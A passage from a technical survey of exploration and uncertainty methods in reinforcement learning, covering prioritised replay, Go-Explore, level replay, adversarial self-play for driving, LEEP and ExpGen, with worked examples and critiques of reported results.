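where $N$ is the number of transitions in memory. (The method also divides all the weights by the largest one, for stability.) With $\beta=1$, a transition that comes up four times as often counts for a quarter as much each time, so the average update has the same direction as under uniform sampling. The network takes several small steps instead of one large one, which is less likely to disrupt it. Schaul and colleagues start $\beta$ at 0.4 and raise it to 1 by the end of training.

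This correction limits how much prioritised replay can improve robustness. By the end of training, rare states carry no more weight in the average update than they would under uniform sampling. Prioritised replay's main benefit is therefore faster learning from the same memory.

That benefit is large. DQN with prioritised replay beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same formula to train language models. In a toy task where one wrong move ends the episode, Schaul and colleagues gave the agent a memory with a single success among many failures. Choosing which transitions to replay with perfect hindsight made learning exponentially faster than choosing them at random. But the agent did not have to find that success itself. An agent that moves at random will almost never succeed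 when the task is long, as in the chain task that Osband and colleagues used, and replay does not improve those odds until the agent has succeeded once.

### Separating surprise from noise

TD errors also come from randomness. If the agent's estimate is off by $e$ and the target has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared TD error is $e^2+\sigma^2$. Training shrinks $e$ but not $\sigma^2$, so, as in the noisy-TV problem, the agent can keep replaying a noisy transition long after it has learned the average.

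In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues replace the TD error with

$$p_i=\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{\mathcal{E}_i}{\mathcal{A}_i}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{E}_i$ is the epistemic uncertainty and $\mathcal{A}_i$ the aleatoric. The formula comes from a simple estimation problem. Suppose the agent's belief about an unknown average has variance $\mathcal{E}$, and it makes one more observation with noise of variance $\mathcal{A}$. If everything is normally distributed, the variance of its belief falls to $\mathcal{E}\mathcal{A}/(\mathcal{E}+\mathcal{A})$. The priority is the information gain, meaning the resulting drop in entropy, which measures how spread out the belief is.

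For example, an agent's estimate might be off by 0.2 for a noisy transition it has learned well and by 1 for a predictable transition it has learned poorly.

| | Noisy transition | Under-learned transition |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the estimate | 0.04 | 1 |
| Variance of the target | 4 | 0.25 |
| Typical TD error | 2.01 | 1.12 |
| Information gain, if the agent knew its true error | 0.005 | 0.80 |
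| Information gain, measured from a typical sampled target | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Priorities based on the TD error favour the noisy transition by almost two to one, whereas the ideal information gain favours the under-learned one by about 160 to one. A real agent has no access to its true error, so the method estimates $\mathcal{E}$ by adding the ensemble's disagreement to the squared distance between the average prediction and the sampled target. The distance term helps when all the ensemble members agree on a wrong value. But the sampled target is noisy, and some of that noise gets back into $\mathcal{E}$. The last row of the table includes this noise, with the disagreement set to zero for simplicity. Dividing by $\mathcal{A}$ still puts the under-learned transition ahead, but by less than three to one.

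The division also lowers the priority of transitions that are both under-learned and noisy. One with a squared error of 1 and a variance of 4 has an ideal priority of only 0.11, a seventh of that of the predictable transition. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn as much as possible from each update, but a dangerous situation may well be both unfamiliar and unpredictable, and the agent would then put off learning about it.

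In a gridworld with random rewards near the start and a large, reliable reward at the end, an agent that prioritized replay by TD error kept replaying the noisy cells. When it prioritized by information gain instead, it concentrated on the later part of the route and learned faster. Priorities based on visit counts, which track epistemic uncertainty well in a small grid, also worked better than priorities based on TD error.

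On 57 Atari games, an agent with ten heads that each predict quantiles of the return had a higher median score when it prioritized resampling by information gain rather than by the TD error. Both versions used the same network, so the choice of priority accounts for the difference. Information gain also did better than epistemic uncertainty alone. However, each result averages only three runs, and the two games the paper highlights for their large gains, Asterix and Chopper Command, were among the five used to tune the method.

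The agents trained and played in the same environments, so none of the experiments tested distribution shift. The results show that epistemic uncertainty can help an agent learn efficiently from its memory, but not that it helps the agent cope better with unfamiliar states.

### Starting from the frontier

Starting from a different state gives the agent new data. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) used this to solve two problems with exploration bonuses. The first, detachment, can occur when an agent explores half of one maze, wanders into another and finishes that one. By then it has used up the bonuses on the way back to the first maze, and its network may have forgotten the route. The second, derailment, occurs when random moves throw the agent off course on its way back to a promising state, as on the frozen lake.

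Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has visited. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each Atari screen to an 11-by-8-pixel grey image and treats screens with the same image as one state. It repeatedly picks a state from the archive, favouring promising ones such as those it has seldom visited, resets the simulator to that state and explores from there. On Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need hundreds of precise moves between rewards, Go-Explore averaged about 43,800 points, compared with around 11,500 for the best earlier agents with exploration bonuses. With some hand-coded knowledge of the game, such as the character's position and room, it averaged over 660,000.

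Exploration produced sequences of moves that worked in a version of the game without randomness, but even a small disturbance could break them. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore added a second phase, in which a network learned to imitate the best sequences despite random variation. Because the network learned from those sequences rather than the whole archive, the final policy could still fail in states the search had visited.

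Many real systems cannot jump to a saved state. *Directed Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Brunskill, 2019) instead trains a policy to reach any state it receives as a goal. In half of the episodes, the agent picks goals at random from a list of the most uncertain states in its memory, goes to each one and makes a random move there. Picking at random gives some protection against bad estimates. If a faulty estimate always ranks one state just above another, an agent that maximises a bonus may never visit the second, but this agent will visit both.

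In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, agents learned fastest with uncertain goals and second fastest with random goals. A reward bonus computed from the same uncertainty did no better than plain DQN. Much of the gain therefore came from committing to a goal, and the uncertainty estimate added to it. The tests did not alter the environment after training.

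### A humanoid on the edge of falling

Some uncertain states are not worth visiting. For example, a humanoid robot that has tipped too far will fall whatever it does, and it learns little from more data on such falls. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when choosing starting states.

They already had a balancing policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. They wanted a monitor that would hand control to this policy before a fall became unavoidable, so the monitor had to predict which states the balancing policy could recover from within three seconds. Placing the simulated robot in arbitrary poses would often have pushed parts of its body through each other or the floor, which corrupts the simulation. The robot had to reach new states by moving, in a loop with three steps:

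1. Run the balancing policy, and train one network to predict how close the robot will come to standing still and upright. Estimate the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction.
2. Train a separate explorer to reach states where the uncertainty is high, while avoiding states where the network confidently predicts failure.
3. Start the balancing policy from the uncertain states that the explorer reached, record whether it recovers, and add the results to the data.

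Feng and colleagues then tested the monitor on shoves from an unfamiliar distribution, with a force of 100 newtons for one second. It correctly classified 67% of the recoverable states at first and 89% after 30 rounds. For the hardest group of states, the figure rose from 43% to 87%. This is direct evidence that seeking out uncertain states can improve predictions under distribution shift.

The balancing policy never changed, so the robot learned more about which falls it could prevent but did not get better at preventing them. The monitor still reduced falls, as the next table shows for simulated walking with shoves lasting up to 0.3 seconds. The degraded walking policy had noisy and missing sensor readings.

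| Walking policy | Falls without the monitor | Falls with the monitor | Trials in which the monitor intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

Part of this reduction comes from having a good balancing policy to switch to. Feng and colleagues did not compare fall rates with those of a monitor trained without the explorer, so exploration's contribution to preventing falls is unknown.

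They did compare ways of exploring on a simulated car that drives at a fixed speed and can only steer. With random steering, the monitor could confidently identify 27% of the recoverable states, and with their explorer, 66%. When they also let the explorer slide the car sideways, the figure rose to 92%, so the main limit was the set of actions available to the explorer. The humanoid's explorer could only adjust the hips and push the torso, so it may have missed states that a different kind of accident would produce.

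### Choosing which levels to practise

Resampling whole environments has produced some of the clearest gains on unseen levels. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Minqi Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) chooses the next Procgen level by how much the agent is likely to learn from replaying it. (Minqi Jiang is not the Jiang who led the work on EDE.) Unlike prioritised experience replay, it collects new experience each time, so the agent can reach parts of the level it missed before.

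After each episode, the level gets a score $S_i$ equal to the average size of the errors in the agent's value estimates along the way. The agent mostly plays unseen levels at first, then increasingly replays old ones, choosing level $i$ with probability

$$P(i)=(1-\rho)\,P_S(i)+\rho\,P_C(i)$$

$P_S$ favours levels with high scores, and $P_C$ favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time. $P_C$ is needed because a level's score dates from the last time the agent played it, and the agent has changed since then. With the settings used for Procgen, $\rho$ is 0.1 and $P_S$ is proportional to $1/\text{rank}^{10}$, so the level with the second-highest score is about a thousand times less likely than the top one. About 90% of replays therefore go to the level with the highest current score. Each play updates the level's score, so the top level keeps changing.

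The agents trained with PPO on Procgen's usual training levels and were tested on unseen ones. Prioritised level replay raised the average normalised score by 28% compared with choosing levels uniformly, with statistically significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. Adding a form of data augmentation increased the total gain to 76%. In bigfish, level replay alone raised the score from 3.7 to 10.9.

These gains look more consistent than EDE's. EDE scored lower than PPO in half of the games, whereas level replay's average score tied with plain PPO's in maze and was higher in every other game. Level replay also narrowed the average gap between scores on training levels and new ones, which suggests it improved generalisation and not just overall skill. In a MiniGrid maze task, agents that practised on 6,000 selected levels outscored agents that drew freely from about four billion, although this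 comparison used only three runs.

Level replay, however, scores levels by value error, not epistemic uncertainty. Minqi Jiang and colleagues also tried scoring levels by the policy's uncertainty about which action to take, and the results varied from game to game. Their study therefore supports choosing levels carefully, but not using any particular measure of uncertainty to choose them.

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, come closer to using epistemic uncertainty. Their agent first learns a model of how the environments work, without any task, and then trains on tasks inside that model. In the first stage, their method, WAKER, collects more data from environments where it estimates the model's errors are largest. They report that the resulting policies did better in out-of-distribution environments than policies trained with several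 alternative methods, including uniform sampling of environments.

The theory behind WAKER bounds how far a policy trained in the model can fall short of the best one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\times\text{(average model error)}$$

where the average is over the states that an ideal explorer would visit in search of errors. Reducing the largest error across environments therefore improves the worst-case guarantee. The guarantee is loose, though. With $\gamma=0.9$ the multiplier is 360, while the highest possible total reward is 10, so the bound tells us nothing unless the average error is below about 3%. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the bound.

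### Drivers that look for each other's weaknesses

A driving agent also has to react to other drivers. In self-play, copies of the same policy control all the cars, so the policy may adapt to its own driving style. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) introduces UncArms, short for "uncertainty arms race", which makes half of the cars deliberately confusing.

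Each scenario has 32 agents, all controlled by one network. In every episode, a random half are neutral and just try to drive well. The others also earn a reward for making their three nearest neighbours more uncertain:

$$R_i(t)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{nearest 3}}\bigl[u_j(t)-u_j(t-1)\bigr]$$

An extra input to the network specifies the agent's role. The uncertainty $u_j$ is how much the network's value estimates and action preferences vary across five runs with dropout. Probing agents are rewarded for the change in uncertainty, which makes them create new uncertainty and find new tricks as the neutral drivers learn to handle the old ones. Rewarding the level of uncertainty would encourage them to stay close to neighbours that were already uncertain. The extra reward is absent for the first 750 million of the 1.5 billion training steps, so every agent learns to drive before the disruption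 begins. In tests, all agents use the neutral role and do not compute uncertainty.

Marvi and colleagues trained on recorded traffic scenarios from Waymo and then tested on two other driving datasets, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, without further training.

| Test data | Score, ordinary self-play | Score, UncArms | Collisions, ordinary self-play | Collisions, UncArms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, new scenarios | 99.29% | 99.41% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
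| nuPlan | 97.97% | 99.12% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03% | 82.39% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

UncArms scored higher than ordinary self-play, a strong baseline, on all three datasets. Its advantage was larger on the unfamiliar datasets, which test transfer. Collisions hardly changed, so UncArms mainly helped the cars complete their routes. On Argoverse 2, for example, they reached their goals 93.1% of the time, compared with 89.3% for self-play.

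The paper defines a success as reaching the goal without a collision, but a car that collides in 9.5% of episodes could succeed in at most 90.5% of them. The scores and collision rates must therefore measure different things, so the scores should not be read as rates of collision-free driving. The comparison between the two methods may still be fair if both were evaluated the same way.

In the transfer tests, the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and did not react to the car under test. This raises the collision rate for every method and leaves out the interactive driving that UncArms is meant to teach.

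The ablations used only Waymo. Adding dropout to ordinary self-play lowered the score to 98.50%, so the gain did not come from dropout itself. Agents that were not told their role scored 99.18%, slightly below ordinary self-play. Marvi and colleagues did not try probing agents with a different goal, such as getting in their neighbours' way. Their results suggest that difficult neighbours help, but not that uncertainty is the best measure of difficulty. The uncertainty estimate did identify hard situations, since the failure rate was 15.0% in the most uncertain tenth of cases and 1.0% in the least uncertain tenth.

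### When resampling makes an agent worse

Practising hard cases more often can teach an agent the wrong odds. Suppose a road is icy on 10% of trips and the driver cannot tell in advance. Driving fast earns 1 on a dry road and −4 on ice, while driving slowly always earns 0.3. Driving fast earns 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the training program picks icy trips half of the time because they are difficult for the agent, the average for driving fast drops to −1.5 and the agent learns to drive slowly. If a cautious driver is preferable, the reward should reflect that, because the caution here comes only from how the trips were sampled.

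*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift. The shift does harm when the agent can't observe the resampled feature. If the driver could see the ice, it could learn one speed for dry roads and another for icy ones, and extra practice on ice would not distort either. The paper's remedy, SAMPLR, still lets the training program choose difficult levels, but makes the hidden features follow their true probabilities given what the agent has observed so far. SAMPLR requires knowing those probabilities, which may be difficult outside a simulator.

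Resampling can also crowd out ordinary cases. Schaul and colleagues found that if an agent always replays the transition with the largest error, the memory may discard transitions with a small initial error before the agent ever replays them. That is one reason they sample at random. Level replay improved scores only when some replays were of levels the agent had not played recently. In UncArms, raising the share of probing agents from 50% to 75% lowered the Waymo score from 99.41% to 99.04% and made the results vary much more between runs. With 25% the score was 99.40%, so a few probing agents were enough.

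A training program that picks the levels with the lowest reward will often pick unsolvable mazes, which can't teach the agent anything. Many methods therefore choose levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the agent's own. Regret is zero in an unsolvable maze, but calculating it requires knowing the best policy, so practical methods use rough substitutes.

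Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two of these substitutes in a robot navigation task. They found that the scores were a poor guide to which levels the agent could still learn from, and that much of the practice went to levels it had already mastered. Their alternative scores each level by

$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate. A level that it solves half of the time scores 0.25, one that it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. Agents trained this way did better than those trained with earlier methods in four sets of environments, including on the solvable levels that each agent found hardest.

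This score has two weaknesses. $p(1-p)$ is also the variance of a coin toss, so a level that depends on luck can keep the top score of 0.25 even when the agent has nothing left to learn. A solvable level that the agent has not yet solved scores 0, just like an impossible one. The humanoid's explorer faces a similar problem when it avoids states that it confidently predicts are unrecoverable. This is reasonable while the balancing policy stays fixed, but if the policy were still learning, some of those states could become recoverable, and the robot would need to try them again.

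## Can an agent correct itself by exploring after deployment?

Exploration bonuses and resampling apply during training. After deployment, an agent with a fixed policy can repeat a useless action, like the grid-world agent that walks into a wall until the episode ends. It might escape if it treated the first failed move as evidence that its value estimates for that state were wrong, and tried a different action.

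### Twenty wrong guesses

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, study this problem with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and picks one of ten labels. A correct guess ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent then guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times.

The researchers trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until time ran out, because its choice depended only on the picture, which stayed the same. Poor exploration in training can't explain this failure, because the researchers had filled the replay buffer with every possible guess for every training picture.

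Two simple changes gave better results on new pictures without affecting the training score. With one, the agent guessed at random after its first mistake. With the other, it used a process of elimination, trying labels from most to least likely.

For example, suppose only four labels are plausible for a new picture, with probabilities of 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%.

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
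|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | 7.2 |
| Draw each guess at random, with the best fixed probabilities | 2.2 |
| Start with the most likely label, then guess at random among the four | 1.4 |
| Process of elimination | 0.6 |

The first strategy is wrong 36% of the time and then loses all 20 points, for an average loss of 7.2 points. Elimination loses an average of 0.16 × 1 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.04 × 3 = 0.6 points. Both are right on the first guess 64% of the time, so they would score the same on an ordinary test of classification accuracy.

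The random strategy in the second row is for an agent with no memory of its earlier guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that, without a time limit, such an agent does best by choosing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Here, it chooses the four labels 44%, 22%, 22% and 11% of the time. It may repeat wrong guesses, but it will eventually try the correct label.

### A visible task that is partly hidden

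Nothing in this game is hidden in the usual sense, because the picture determines the label. But the agent has seen too few pictures to know exactly how pictures map to labels, so it can't be sure of the label. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. In their *epistemic POMDP*, the hidden part is which environment the agent is in.

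The agent starts with a prior, $P(\mathcal M)$, which is how plausible each environment $\mathcal M$ was before training. The training data $\mathcal D$ narrows the prior to a posterior, $P(\mathcal M\mid\mathcal D)$. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP takes place in one environment drawn from the posterior, and the agent acts without being told which one it is. In the guessing game, each environment in the posterior is a different rule for labelling pictures that fits the training set.

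If the prior is right, performance in this imagined problem equals expected performance in the real test:

$$J_{\text{epistemic POMDP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal M\sim P(\mathcal M)}\left[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\mid\mathcal D\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. The proof is short, because the epistemic POMDP draws its environments from exactly the beliefs that the right-hand side averages over. "The prior is right" means that the true environment really is a random draw from $P(\mathcal M)$. If the prior gives no weight to icy roads, a policy can be optimal in the epistemic POMDP and still fail on ice. The result also concerns the average return, so it doesn't limit how badly a policy can do in any one environment.

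The best policy for a new environment may be a poor choice in every training environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time. With enough training, it learns to read the map of every training zoo perfectly. But if it can read only 80% of new maps, it would do better to peek. Standard training won't teach it to peek, because reading the map always worked better in the training zoos.

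An agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain, so making all of its actions more random is not a reliable fix. Suppose the agent must make 50 left-or-right choices and starts again if it misses the goal. It knows that the correct choices are either all left or all right, but not which. A memoryless agent should choose randomly at the first step and then stick to that direction, which succeeds in half of its attempts. If it also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each later step, it succeeds in only about 0.3% of attempts. An agent with no randomness keeps trying the same direction, so it never succeeds if that direction is wrong.

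The epistemic POMDP resembles meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt to environments drawn from a known distribution. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on the epistemic POMDP, notes that the variety of environments is part of the task in meta-reinforcement learning, whereas the epistemic POMDP has one true environment and the agent is uncertain about it only because its data is limited.

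### LEEP

Solving an epistemic POMDP exactly is impractical for video games, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate the solution with an algorithm called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). LEEP uses PPO to train four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels. The samples are drawn with replacement, so some levels appear more than once in a sample and others are missing. Each sample serves as a guess about what the full range of levels is like.

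In use, LEEP merges the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescaling the results to sum to 1, so the agent can still try an action that only one policy favors. Suppose three policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. The highest probability is 0.9 for both directions, so the merged policy goes each way half the time, whereas a plain average would go left 70% of the time.

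During training, each policy also pays a penalty for differing from the merged policy:

$$\mathcal L(\pi_i)=\mathcal L^{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_s\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{merged}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\alpha$ is 1. The penalty discourages solutions that work only on a policy's own levels.

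Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games known for large drops in performance on new levels. LEEP clearly beat PPO in maze, heist and dodgeball and matched it in bigfish. With only 50 training levels in maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained network, but LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and merging the policies by averaging them also did worse than LEEP.

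LEEP did much worse when other researchers ran it on all 16 games. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023), it scored higher than PPO on new levels in only three games: maze, heist and bigfish. In starpilot it scored 3.2 on new levels to PPO's 24.9, and only 5.3 on the training levels, so it had failed to learn the game. These runs were limited to 25 million steps, which LEEP's four policies had to share. But doubling the steps didn't help in miner, where LEEP's score on new levels stayed close to 1.

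### Exploration as a skill that transfers

LEEP responds to disagreement by choosing almost at random, which is a slow way to search a maze. ExpGen (short for "explore to generalize"), a method from Zisselman and colleagues, instead uses a separate policy trained only to explore. It relies on the finding that skill at exploring transfers to new levels much better than skill at earning rewards.

The exploration policy gets no task reward. At each step it earns

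$$r(s_t)=\log\|s_t-s_t^{\text{NN}}\|$$

where $s_t^{\text{NN}}$ is the second most similar state that it has already visited in the same episode. It therefore earns more by going somewhere unlike the places it has just been. This is a form of maximum-entropy exploration. Like the state-entropy term that Ashlag and colleagues used, it encourages the agent to spread out its visits and doesn't fade during training, because the comparison starts afresh in every episode. The policy also has a memory, since it needs to know where it has been.

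Zisselman and colleagues trained exploration policies and ordinary reward-seeking policies on 200 levels each, then measured what share of its score each type lost on new levels.

| Game | Loss on new levels, exploration policy | Loss on new levels, reward-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The pattern held in every Procgen game except ninja. The size of the difference is less certain. The exploration policy lost between 8% and 20% in a separate set of maze runs that varied which neighbour the reward used. The two columns also show different kinds of score. An explorer that misses one corridor still earns most of its reward, but an agent that misses the cheese at the end of the maze earns nothing.

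The likely explanation is that a reward-seeking agent can memorise a route for each training maze, and those routes are useless elsewhere. An explorer can use a general rule that works in many mazes, such as following the wall on its right. Memory alone doesn't lead an agent to such a rule. Zisselman and colleagues tested an agent with memory that could see only its own position, not the walls or the goal. It learned to solve 85% of its 128 training mazes by using its memory to recognise which one it was in, but on new mazes it did no better than random play.

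### How ExpGen decides when to explore

ExpGen trains ten reward-seeking policies and one exploration policy. In a new level it repeats these steps:

1. Each reward-seeking policy proposes an action.
2. If enough of them agree, the agent takes that action.
3. If they disagree, the exploration policy takes over for a short, random number of steps.

The random number prevents a loop in which the explorer moves the agent one cell and the others immediately agree on moving it back. The networks do not learn during the test. The agent moves until it reaches a state where its existing policies agree.

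With PPO as the underlying algorithm, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP and 56% for PPO alone. In heist, ExpGen solved 74% of new levels, compared with 45% for LEEP and 24% for PPO alone. PPO alone did worse in heist than random play did in Keshari's measurements.

In another maze test, the agent moved at random when the ensemble disagreed, instead of following the exploration policy. Its score fell from 8.2 to 6.2, not far above PPO's 5.6, so most of the gain over PPO came from the exploration policy and only a little from detecting disagreement. Training a single policy on a mixture of the task and exploration rewards also helped, but less than ExpGen did.

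ExpGen helps in different games from EDE. The table combines the published scores on new levels.

| Game | PPO | EDE (explores in training) | ExpGen with PPO (explores when its policies disagree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 2.4 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| Bigfish | 2.9 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 13.3 | 2.9 |

EDE is based on Q-learning and ExpGen on PPO, so exploration doesn't account for all of these differences. Still, the results suggest that exploring during training and exploring in unfamiliar states after deployment are not substitutes for each other. Zisselman and colleagues wrote that all the methods they knew of still failed at dodgeball, but EDE had done well on it.

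ExpGen made no difference in fruitbot and scored lower than PPO in plunder (5.5 against 7.8) and leaper (4.0 against 4.9), although the leaper results varied widely between runs. Combining ExpGen with IDAAC, which is much stronger than PPO in plunder and leaper, removed most of this disadvantage. The combination kept IDAAC's high scores in games such as bigfish and more than doubled its score in heist, from 3.5 to 7.2.

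The number of policies that had to agree also varied by game. The best setting was eight out of ten in heist and six in maze, but only one or two in 12 of the 16 games. An agent that needs only one vote never has to explore, so in most of Procgen the best-tuned version of ExpGen seldom or never used its exploration policy. The variation between games is also a practical weakness, because someone has to choose the threshold before knowing what the new environment will be like.

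### Newer tests

Keshari's 2026 experiments found the same problem with fixed choices in heist as in miner. PPO agents completed 29% of new heist levels when they drew actions from their learned probabilities, but only 5% when they always took the most probable action. Keshari also tested whether duplicate buttons explained the gap. Several Procgen buttons do the same thing, so a move whose probability is split between buttons can lose to a less probable move. Adding up those probabilities before choosing didn't raise the scores, which fits the explanation that the agents were repeating failed moves.

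Randomness got the heist agents unstuck but didn't help them find the gem. Even after 25 million training steps, they did no better than random play on new levels. In fruitbot, always taking the most probable action scored 25.8, compared with 22.9 with randomness, so an agent that explored at every step would lose points there.

People can also demonstrate exploratory behaviour. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, recorded people playing 200 levels each of maze and heist. Some players saw the whole level, while "blindfolded" players saw only their immediate surroundings and had to search. The researchers then trained a network to copy each group and gave both networks a view of the whole level. The network that copied the blindfolded players did significantly better on new levels. The result also held for a real robot inserting pegs into holes,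 where the blindfolded person controlling the robot could not see the hole's shape.

Their theory explains why. One term in their bound on the cloned policy's shortfall grows with

$$\sqrt{I/m}$$

where $I$ is how much the demonstrator's behaviour reflects information about the specific task and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving $I$ therefore reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. The blindfold costs little as long as the demonstrator can still finish the task, but it would be a poor choice if searching used up something valuable.

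Exploration can also reveal a hidden change in dynamics, such as a slippery floor. The method in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) uses a short stretch of exploratory movement to infer which dynamics are probably in effect, then selects a suitable policy without further training. Its theory allows for new dynamics but assumes that the states and actions at the start of the test lie within the support of the training data, so it doesn't cover an agent that starts in an OOD state.

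In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), the agent keeps adjusting as it acts. It predicts the outcome of each action and uses its prediction errors to update a compact internal description of the environment's physics, which its policy also uses. The agent needs no reward signal after deployment, which is useful because a robot in someone's home may be unable to measure its own success.

### Agents that go on learning

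ExpGen copes with a new level but doesn't learn from it. If an environment changes permanently, an agent may need to keep training and exploring. *Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2019) points out that by the time the environment changes, count-based exploration bonuses have usually faded and that the members of a bootstrapped ensemble have come to agree, even about states that now behave differently. This is because both methods measure how much data the agent has, not whether the data is out of date.

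A bonus based on a learned model of the dynamics should do better, since the model's predictions go wrong when the dynamics change. Lin and colleagues tested one such method, VIME, which rewards the agent for transitions from which its model learns a lot. Halfway through training on each of four simulated control tasks, they changed something, such as the position of an object, without telling the agent. VIME worked well when the agent had to catch a ball in a cup, where the dynamics are fairly easy to learn. In other tasks it became unstable after the change and often ended up with a poor policy. The researchers suggest that the bonus led the agent to explore the dynamics of everything it saw, whether or not that helped with the task.

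Their own method ignores novelty and uses failure as the signal. The agent chooses continuous actions from a normal distribution, and its spread depends on how much reward the agent expects. In a simple one-step problem, where only actions in a distant interval of width $w$ earn a reward of 1, the best standard deviation is approximately

$$\sigma^*=\frac{w}{\sqrt{2\pi e}\,V}$$

where $V$ is the expected reward. For an interval of width 1, an expected reward of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 2.4, and an expected reward of 0.01 gives 24. The worse the agent is doing, the more widely it searches.

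For the control tasks, Lin and colleagues used a more flexible formula with the same downward slope. In most cases, the agents recovered faster than the alternatives. They often beat an agent that was told when the change happened and started from scratch, so their old skills were still useful. However, the method requires a reward that shows success or failure, and it assumes success is still possible from every starting state.

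Bui, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, revive the count-based bonus instead. Their method, DQUCB, estimates how likely the observed next state was, based on recent experience, and divides the bonus by that likelihood:

$$b=\frac{c}{p(s'\mid s,a)}\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the visit count, $H$ is the length of an episode, $\iota$ is a logarithmic term and $c$ is a constant. Suppose an agent has taken an action 10,000 times and its usual outcome has a likelihood of 0.9. If the ground becomes slippery and the agent ends up in a state that had a likelihood of 0.05, the bonus becomes 18 times as large, which is what it would have been after about 31 visits. As the agent gathers data on the new conditions, the likelihood rises and the bonus shrinks again.

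In two grid environments where the ground became more slippery during training, DQUCB lost less reward than the same algorithm with an ordinary count-based bonus. A method that learns a full model of the environment did even better, but needed far more time and memory. A neural-network version of DQUCB also adapted better in a cart-and-pole task and in a simulation that assigned COVID-19 patients to 40 Texas hospitals. The hospital simulation used real patient data, but the researchers created the change by altering a parameter halfway through.

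DQUCB's formula gives it two weaknesses. First, a low likelihood can mean either that the environment has changed or that something rare but normal has happened, so the bonus can confuse epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, a long-standing problem. If a tile has always made the agent slip 10% of the time, each slip temporarily makes the bonus about nine times as large as it would be after a normal step. Second, the bonus changes only for actions that the agent takes. If the agent has stopped using an icy road and the ice has since thawed, it can't learn this from its current road.

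### When a lost agent should not experiment

Even when exploration works, an agent often has to give up reward while it gathers information. An example adapted from Ghosh and colleagues shows how quickly this loss can grow. An agent believes two worlds are equally likely. In one, action A earns 1 each time and action B loses 2. In the other, the two are reversed. Waiting earns nothing in either world.

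If the agent can remember what happened, it should try A once. It loses 0.5 on average on that step, but it then knows which action earns 1 and can repeat it, so its average total reward is positive by the second step. If a wrong move loses 1,000 instead of 2, trying A is worthwhile on average only when the episode lasts more than 500 steps. If the wrong move also ends the episode, the episode would otherwise have to last more than 1,000 steps, and half of all attempts would still lose 1,000.

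Maze and heist suit exploration after deployment because nothing in them can hurt the agent and it can walk back out of a dead end, so a bad move wastes only time. ExpGen's strong results come mainly from these two games. Its exploration policy learns some caution, because the end of an episode also ends its exploration reward. But it learns to avoid only the dangers it met in training, and it also learns to avoid the goal, since reaching it ends the episode too.

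Lin and colleagues' method could be more dangerous outside a simulator because it makes a failing robot move more erratically. That is reasonable for a robot sliding a block across a table, but not for one carrying a hot drink past a child.

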